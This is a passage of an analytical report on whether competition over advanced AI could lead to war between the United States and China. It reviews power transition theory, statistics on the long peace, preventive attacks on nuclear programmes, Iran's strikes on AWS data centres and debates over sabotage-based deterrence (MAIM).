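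Power transition theory rests on more careful research than the Thucydides Trap, but it leaves important questions open. Jack Levy, one of the reviewers in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), notes that its supporters have disagreed about whether war comes before or after the rising state takes the lead. They have said more about how often war occurs than about why. Levy points out that a rising state has good reason to wait until it is stronger, and he treats an attack by the rising state and a preventive attack by the declining state as separate routes to war. He agrees with Chan that transitions are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but notes that they could still make it much more likely.

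The theory's supporters say America's rise was peaceful because the United States was content with the order Britain had built. Whether China is content with the order America built is much disputed, and researchers have no accepted way to measure such satisfaction.

Power transition theory also gives little guidance on the United States and China, because whether they are in a transition depends heavily on how power is measured. The theory's usual test is whether the challenger has reached 80% of the leader's power, which its supporters mostly measure by the size of the economy. China's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but larger than America's after adjusting for prices. In AI, the gap between the two countries looks small if measured by their models and large if measured by computing power.

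### Two long periods of peace that ended

Great powers have twice before gone several decades without a general war in Europe. From 1815 to 1853, no two of them fought each other. Historians often credit the Concert of Europe, an arrangement in which Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and later France consulted one another when a dispute threatened the peace. When Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, the powers met in London and agreed to make it an independent, neutral state, which made them less likely to fight over it. But these governments were exhausted by more than 20 years of war with France and afraid of revolution at home, so historians may give diplomacy too much credit.

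The revolutions of 1848 weakened this partnership and brought new leaders to power, including Louis-Napoleon in France, who wanted to revise the settlement of 1815. In 1853 Russia demanded the right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire and occupied two Ottoman provinces to enforce the demand. The other powers drafted a compromise, which Russia accepted, but the Ottomans insisted on changes that Russia refused. The Ottomans declared war that October, and Britain and France joined them the following March. By 1871 the great powers had fought three more wars, between Austria and France, Austria and Prussia, and Prussia and France.

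The second peace lasted from 1871 to 1914, but only in Europe, since Russia and Japan fought a major war in 1904–05. Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor until 1890, built alliances that kept France isolated and restrained Austria and Russia in the Balkans. Many people at the time believed that trade had made war between industrial countries irrational. Diplomats managed one crisis after another, including two over Morocco and several in the Balkans. A conference of ambassadors in London kept the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 from spreading.

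In the summer of 1914 this diplomacy failed within about five weeks. A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June, and Austria declared war on Serbia a month later. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany declared war on Russia and France. The alliances that had once restrained their members now drew them into the war.

The naval race between Britain and Germany alarmed the public most, but it eased after 1912, while the race on land continued. Russia had begun an army expansion due for completion in 1917, and Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, feared that Germany would then have little chance of winning a war. Historians still disagree about how much this fear influenced the decision for war, but it closely matches the commitment problem.

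Neither peace ended because of a gradual decline, and its length did not indicate that it was about to end. In 1913 Europe had gone 42 years without a general war, and its diplomats had just contained a crisis in the Balkans, where the next war began. The wars that followed both grew out of disputes involving a weaker third party, the Ottoman Empire in one case and Serbia in the other.

### Fighting since 1945

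The present peace has lasted longer, but it has included fighting between rival powers. Chinese troops entered the Korean War in October 1950 and fought American forces until the armistice of July 1953. More than 33,000 Americans died in battle, and by China's own count nearly 200,000 of its people died. Soviet pilots also secretly fought American aircraft, which put two nuclear-armed states in direct conflict. Both governments kept quiet about the Soviet role, which made it easier to avoid a wider war.

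China and the Soviet Union clashed along their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. India and Pakistan, which are not great powers, fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. They fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire for four days.

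Nuclear-armed states have therefore used force against each other four or five times, and they kept the fighting limited each time. These cases are too few to show that such fighting will always stay limited, and the participants could not know at the time that it would.

Scholars disagree about why there was no larger war. John Lewis Gaddis, the historian who popularised the name in *The Long Peace* (1986), emphasised nuclear weapons, the relative simplicity of a world with two superpowers, and reconnaissance satellites, which let each side monitor the other. Others credit trade, the spread of democracy or a growing norm against conquest. The United Nations Charter made that norm law in 1945, and Russia broke it by invading Ukraine in 2022.

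There has been only one such period, and most of these influences grew stronger at about the same time, so it's very hard to tell which of them kept the peace. The risk from AI depends on which it was. If it was nuclear weapons, AI that could find and destroy them would be a grave danger. If it was a norm against conquest, AI would threaten the peace mainly by making conquest look easy enough to tempt a government into breaking the norm.

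### Could the long peace be luck?

Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the decline of great-power war reflects a real change in how people and governments behave. The statisticians who disagree claim only that a peace this long could easily have happened without any change, not that nothing has changed.

The simplest way to test this is to assume that great-power wars begin at random, at a constant average rate. If the rate is r wars a year, the probability of going t years without one is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At two wars a century, r is 0.02, and the probability of no such war in the 73 years from 1953 to 2026 is e^(−1.46), or about 0.23. At four wars a century, it is e^(−2.92), or about 0.05.

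| Wars per century | Chance of 73 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 5.8 | 0.01 | 44% |

If great powers fought an average of two wars a century, a peace this long would not be unusual. It would have to last about 150 years before its probability fell to 0.05. The last row uses the actual record from 1815 to 1953, which includes at least eight wars between great powers: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars and the Korean War. If all eight count, the peace since then is strong evidence that the rate has fallen.

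The argument therefore depends heavily on which wars are counted. A rate of two a century fits the world wars alone, and Korea was much smaller than either. If Korea is left out, the peace began in 1945 and has lasted 81 years, and the probability of a peace that long at that rate is about 0.20. If Korea is included, the smaller wars of the nineteenth century should be too. Combining the rate of two a century with a 1953 starting date mixes the two definitions, though this changes the result only slightly.

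Gaddis wrote about the long peace in 1986 because it was already remarkable, so only the 40 years since then can independently test the idea. At four great-power wars a century, the chance of 40 years without one is about 0.20, so going that long without one is only weak evidence that the rate has changed.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed how deadly each war was in the full record of wars between states from 1823 to 2003, 95 in all. Most wars are small and a few are enormous, so the average death toll is not very informative. Among the larger wars, those that killed ten times as many people were only about 3.4 times as rare. With this pattern, decades can pass without a huge war even if the risk never changes. When Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk, many contained a peace like the one since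 1945. He estimated that the post-1945 peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion in 2016 from estimates of war deaths over about 2,000 years. They argued that the deadliest wars are so far apart that seven decades without one cannot show a decline. They also argued that the average of past deaths probably understates the danger, because the worst possible war has not yet happened. Estimates of ancient death tolls are unreliable, but the argument about the gaps between wars does not depend on them.

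In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller examined how readily states use force and how deadly their wars become. He found no steady decline in the use of force, which was common during the Cold War and fell only afterwards. He also found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow very large. The second finding is more worrying for the United States and China, because it suggests that they could not count on keeping a war small, so their safety depends on avoiding one.

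Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård disagreed with Clauset in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020). They searched the Correlates of War data on 95 wars from 1816 to 2007 for a year after which the pattern of battle deaths changed. Clauset had concentrated on the larger wars, but they modelled small and large ones together, which gave them more information. The most likely year of change was 1950, and wars after it tended to be less deadly.

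These results conflict less than they appear to, because the typical war could have become smaller while the risk of a catastrophic one stayed the same. There is fairly good evidence that typical wars have changed. Wars between great powers are so rare that the statistics are compatible with both a large fall in risk and no fall at all. But there are good reasons outside the statistics, such as nuclear weapons, to think that the risk has fallen.

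### What forecasters expect

One way to estimate the risk uses only the length of the current peace. Suppose that in 1953 a person had thought every yearly risk of great-power war, from zero to certainty, equally likely. After 73 years without such a war, that person should put the chance of one in the next ten years at 10/84, or about 12%. This estimate is probably too high, because few people would have started out thinking a 90% yearly risk was as likely as a 1% risk. It also covers every pair of great powers, so the chance of a war between the United States and China would be smaller.

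Published forecasts vary widely, partly because forecasters are asked different questions. In a survey that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published in February 2025, about 40% of some 350 strategists and foresight specialists expected a world war involving several great powers by 2035. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability they assigned to one. If every respondent's estimate of the probability rose from 45% to 55%, the share expecting a war would rise from zero to 100%.

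In a study published in October 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5%, and the median superforecaster said 1%. The probability of a war between the United States and China may well be higher than either figure, because such a war could occur without nuclear weapons. But neither figure is a firm minimum, because a nuclear war could involve Russia and not China.

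The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of five, even though both groups answered the same question. Few forecasters have ever had their predictions about great-power war tested, so a good record of predicting elections or prices may not mean they can predict such a war.

### Applying the record to AI

The arms-race studies measured growth in armies, navies and military budgets. Companies do most of the spending on frontier AI, so by these measures much of the present competition would not count as an arms race. Miller doubts how far conclusions drawn from battleships, or even nuclear weapons, apply today. The findings apply more directly to the two countries' ordinary military build-ups, which continue alongside the competition over AI and might speed up because of it.

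Past shifts in power were also slower than the shift some people expect from AI. Germany took decades to overtake Britain in industry, and even Russia's military programme before 1914 would have taken years to complete. Sudden shifts are harder to bargain over than slow ones, so if AI moved power between states within months, the danger would tend to be greater than past transitions suggest. Those transitions would be a better guide if AI's military effects arrived gradually, as armed forces learned to use it.

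A new technology can also make the historical record misleading. In 1945, a careful analyst could have counted seven great-power wars in the previous 130 years and predicted about four more by 2026, but only the Korean War followed. Most explanations of that error begin with nuclear weapons, which had been used twice by then but had too little history for the analyst to estimate their effect. Frontier AI has even less history, and the statistics do not show whether it would make a similar forecast today too high or too low.

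## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

A preventive attack targets a more distant threat than a pre-emptive one, which, according to Military Strategy Magazine, aims to forestall an attack that seems imminent. Governments have used preventive force against several nuclear programmes, but there is no public evidence that any government has attacked another country to stop it building advanced AI.

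### RAND's study of preventive attack

In a May 2025 paper for RAND, Burdette and Demelash examined whether states might start preventive wars over AGI, which they define as AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. They considered three scenarios and concluded that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The final version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

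Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the study's four variables from the final version. They are the kind of shift in power a government expects, how well an attack or other preventive measure would work, what the government would lose by acting, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. A government that expects to lose power may still hold back if an attack would gain it only a few months or would probably lead to nuclear war.

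These variables may explain why a state that already had AGI might be more willing to attack. Suppose the United States had AGI and China was a year away from it. American officials would know from their own systems what China was about to gain. They might also expect American AI to help them find targets and limit China's retaliation, which would make an attack look easier and less risky. If their systems were improving quickly, even a short delay to China's programme could be very valuable.

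If neither country had AGI and China were behind, Chinese officials who ordered an attack would be risking war with a nuclear power because of a forecast about a technology that nobody had yet built. They would also have less risky options, such as copying American models or spending more on their own.

A monopoly could also make its owner more patient. A state whose lead was growing would have little reason to fight and might get what it wanted by threats alone. A state would be most tempted to attack if its monopoly was valuable but about to end.

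The RAND study puts the risk of an attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to develop AGI will stay ahead. Import AI points out that explaining to officials how powerful AI might become could therefore make an attack more likely.

A RAND exercise gives some support to this worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an "AGI". Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to the first state to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. But people in an exercise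 don't have to live with the results, so they may be bolder than real officials.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack was more likely if the two states had already been in violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies were opposed. The link with earlier conflict was statistically significant at the 1% level. Other researchers have since reproduced this result from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the choices behind the analysis.

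The United States and China fit this pattern well because they fought in Korea, their foreign policies often clash, and China is an autocracy. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. But almost none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so this finding is weak evidence of how a government would weigh nuclear retaliation.

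American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest. Some of Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers argued that a strike would only delay China and that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month.

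The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, during its border conflict with China. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. Washington made clear that it opposed an attack. China already had nuclear weapons, though few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities. The Soviet Union did not attack, and historians disagree about whether it ever meant to. The threat may have helped bring China to border talks that autumn, but it did not stop China's nuclear weapons programme.

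In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium, but research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, suggests that it also turned a hesitant Iraqi effort to build nuclear weapons into a determined and secret one. Iraq spent the next decade trying to enrich uranium instead, until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

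Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it nine days later with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Early American estimates of how long the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran restricted international inspections, so inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attack damaged Iran's facilities but didn't settle the dispute, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, this time starting a wider war.

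Attacks on nuclear programmes are still rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Doreen Horschig's dataset, described in *Turning a Blind Eye*, covers attacks from 1942 to 2023 and shows that they have become more common overall. The closest case to an attack on a nuclear-armed state's programme came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. Even that was not an attempt to stop a rival getting the bomb, since Israel had built its weapons long before and Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition.

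### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly is a useful test of RAND's main comparison because the United States had the kind of lead that a state might fight to preserve. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the bomb, argued in 1946 that a realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. President Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

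American leaders had moral objections to starting a war to stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb, and the public had just come through a long war. Leaders also had military reasons for restraint, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender. American intelligence agencies also thought the Soviet Union would most likely need until about 1953 to build a bomb, so officials believed they had more time than they did.

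A monopoly on AGI might be similar. A government could own the best system and still lack the weapons, factories or plans to win a war with it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might prove unworkable. By the time a leading state had done so, its rival might have caught up. But AI could shorten this process if it designed weapons or ran factories itself, and the United States had no comparable help in the 1940s.

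### How an AI programme differs from a nuclear one

A nuclear programme depends on a few specialised plants and on uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce. An AI programme also needs expensive equipment, but its most valuable product, the model's weights, is easy to copy. If there were ten copies in separate places, and an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, it would have only about a 35% chance of destroying them all. An attack would also leave most of the researchers alive and able to start again.

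Computing power is easier to destroy than finished models. An attacker that destroyed half of a country's data centres would halve its compute, even if every model survived. This could slow training for months or years, depending on how quickly the country replaced its chips. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in a war. The usual claim that AI programmes are too dispersed to attack is therefore more convincing for finished models than for training new ones.

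Protecting an AI project from spies could make it more vulnerable to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that such protection may mean concentrating the project at fewer sites, where a single attack could do more damage.

Unlike nuclear weapons programmes, AI also has no agreed threshold. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a nuclear test is hard to hide, even if governments disagree about how close the country is to a bomb. There is no equivalent measurement for the arrival of AGI. An attacker might strike a system that would never have been dangerous, or wait until its rival had already copied and deployed the system it feared. The attacker would also struggle to justify the attack to other governments, because training a model breaks no treaty.

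A state could also try to stop a rival's programme without bombing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using threats of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. They describe steps that escalate from espionage and hidden tampering to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes, though they think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that cyberattacks would be enough. If sabotage could reliably stop a programme, a government would have less reason to bomb it. But a government unwilling to bomb might still try sabotage, and that could start a conflict.

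### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

At least one state has said that it deliberately attacked a commercial data centre. On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain.

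Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. AWS declined to comment on the claim. An American defence contractor said the United States keeps classified work at domestic sites, though the attack might have affected less sensitive military data. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

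AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, which was more than the system could handle. Several large banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption. The effects outside the Gulf were small. Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that Amazon's share price fell sharply and then recovered.

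The damage lasted much longer than the financial shock. AWS later said customers had permanently lost data, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*. In July the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In mid-September AWS still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

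These attacks show that cheap drones can disable data centres for months, and that American nuclear weapons did not protect an American company's property abroad. But Iran was already under attack, so it had much less to lose than a state at peace. Iran also said it struck the data centres because of their military work, not because it feared American AI. The attacks are good evidence that states at war will target data centres, but they do little to show that a state would start a war to destroy them.

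### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants the United States to race to superintelligence should expect a serious risk of war. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It would do so only if it arrived suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. A Chinese or Russian government that shared that assumption would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might strike data centres or chip factories with conventional weapons, cyberattacks or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

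Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but a project that large would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. China might think it could win, but this would require a very close race in which neither side could spare time for safety.

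They also describe a dilemma over espionage. If China can steal American research, the United States will struggle to keep its lead, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Blocking distillation could likewise help the United States stay ahead, but it would also remove one of Beijing's reasons to be patient.

This argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but it doesn't show that war is likely. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either assumption is true, and they may dismiss China's lack of interest too quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations connected to the United States. Washington could therefore race against a rival that was not racing, and Beijing would have little reason to attack until it changed its mind about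 pursuing superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer to stop if each could trust the other. They illustrate this with a game in which two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other 0. (Their table swaps these last two scores, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.) With the corrected scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

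The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 points instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman set the reward low because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control over its AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A government that thought it could avoid these dangers would be much harder to persuade not to race.

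### Would leaders risk nuclear war?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted such a risk over Soviet missiles.

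Whether a state would attack depends heavily on what its leaders believe. Suppose a government thinks a rival's AI programme has a 50% chance of leading to its own subjugation, and that a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the programme. If the strike does not cause a nuclear war, it cuts the risk of subjugation from 50% to 25%. A government that considered nuclear war and subjugation equally bad would accept up to a one-in-three chance that the strike would cause a nuclear war. The table shows how this limit changes under different assumptions.

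| Believed chance of subjugation without a strike | Chance that a strike stops the programme | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |

If the government considered nuclear war twice as bad as subjugation, the limit in the third row would fall from 33% to 14%. For a leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction, the limit would be no higher than the one in the first row, so that leader would have to be almost certain before attacking that the strike would stay limited.

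Leaders have accepted risks this large before. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. The missiles would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, since the United States had many times more nuclear weapons. Kennedy therefore accepted that risk to counter a smaller danger than the one Rendall and colleagues describe, which strengthens their argument.

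During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. American aircraft had photographed the missile sites and could check that the missiles had gone. Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. A crisis over AI would be harder to end this way, because a government could promise to delete a model and keep a copy. Leaders who understood this might avoid starting such a crisis, but if one began, they would have fewer ways to end it.

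Some analysts now openly discuss attacking a rival's AI programme. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS wrote that in some circumstances the US government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China had developed AGI, but that it would have to weigh the risk of a general war. An AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents and hazards, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the proposal as widely criticised and reckless. The proposal is not US government policy, but Chinese planners may not be sure of that and could respond by protecting their data centres or planning strikes on American ones.

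In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making America's AI industry more resilient instead of relying on getting to AGI first. Spare chips, backup power and separate copies of important models could all help reduce a strike's chance of success. In the table, reducing that chance from 50% to 10% lowers the risk of nuclear war that an attacker could accept from 33% to 9%. These measures would not require trust between the United States and China, and either could begin without the other's agreement.

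## Could threats to sabotage AI projects keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think peace is more likely if American and Chinese AI projects stay easy to sabotage. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker can expect its own destruction. Under MAIM, each power threatens to sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, want AI programmes that can survive an attack.

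### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait for the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of a superintelligence that could also harm China. They expect the United States would do the same if China were ahead.

They believe MAIM already describes the situation, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt and the major powers have the means to do it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. Companies could protect themselves better, but this would take time and money away from their research. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands also routinely prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals' technology.

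The possible responses range from espionage to missile strikes on data centres, and then to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a state that suffers a minor attack knows what could follow and has a chance to stop. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing which projects count as threatening, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer products. Inspections could come later, perhaps with help from AI.

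The bargaining model gives a good reason to think that threats of sabotage might keep the peace. If a declining state could always set back its rival's AI, it might never face the collapse in power that tempts it to attack, and peace would not depend on the rival's promises.

It is less clear that MAIM already describes how governments behave. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis asks why governments have not already used threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Covert sabotage might have stayed secret, but governments don't talk as if they expect an attack. In September 2026, CBS News reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson was worried that hasty regulation would lose the United States the race (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). China's government rejected calls to slow down, which it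 saw as an American attempt to stay ahead.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates only if its rival uses its warheads, even if the rival owns thousands. Under MAIM, the threatened state attacks first, and its rival may have done nothing except train a model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

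Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. (Most such attacks would normally be called preventive rather than pre-emptive.) The comparison does not help their case much. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not yet succeeded. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

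*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Suppose the strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, and failure leads to a nuclear war with losses of D. Ignoring a fixed loss from acting, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (1 − π)D/π. With a 10% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than nine times the losses from nuclear war, so it makes sense to wait. Waiting looks much worse in the paper's model of a race to AGI, which assumes that the loser could not strike back. If the loser's nuclear forces would survive, that assumption is wrong and there is much less reason for sabotage.

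Other scholars have proposed a threat more like nuclear deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baum and colleagues, who suggested in 2022 that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This would undermine MAIM, because a state that feared retaliation would be less willing to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

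### Red lines and early warning

For deterrence to work, both sides must know which action would trigger a response, and the state making the threat must notice the action in time. The response must be effective, and the rival must believe it will come. The rival must also expect to be safe if it holds back. Abecassis uses a similar list of seven conditions and concludes that MAIM does not yet meet them.

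Hendrycks would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis thinks that would be too late, because a recursion might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. An earlier line is hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that writes better software will probably be better at AI research too. A state could also advance in steps too small to seem worth a war.

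Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas a government watching a foreign AI company would have to guess how much of the research people were still doing.

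Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks guesses about a rival's AI progress will often be wrong. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials by performing so well for its cost. Counting can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. Closer spying would help, but a rival could mistake it for an attempt to steal the technology.

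Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if recursions were rare. Suppose spies would detect a real recursion 90% of the time and wrongly report one 10% of the time when there was none. If there were a 5% chance that a recursion was under way, about two-thirds of the reports would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but must first make the threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and loosely defined red lines, then use talks to make both more precise. This could work if AI advances slowly, but the first few years would be the riskiest, because governments would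 be making threats before they had reliable information.

### Would sabotage only delay a project?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. In exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

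A delay could still matter, because a six-month setback to American work might almost close the gap between American and Chinese models. But if the United States set Chinese work back by as much in return, the gap might not change.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state may have little to lose by ignoring a threat to sabotage its AI programme, because giving in would also mean losing the programme. Abecassis concludes that the threat would probably have to include attacks on other targets, which would make it more frightening but also more likely to lead to war.

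Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps going. Threats against a recursion might push the rival towards safer methods, and protecting its projects would use up some of its resources. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying MAIM would stop a bid for dominance. A government that knew its rival was determined and well protected would have few options short of war.

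*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), suggests that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects. Weaker security would let rivals follow the projects' progress and give them less need for missiles, but it would also make theft easier.

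### Could the threat itself start a war?

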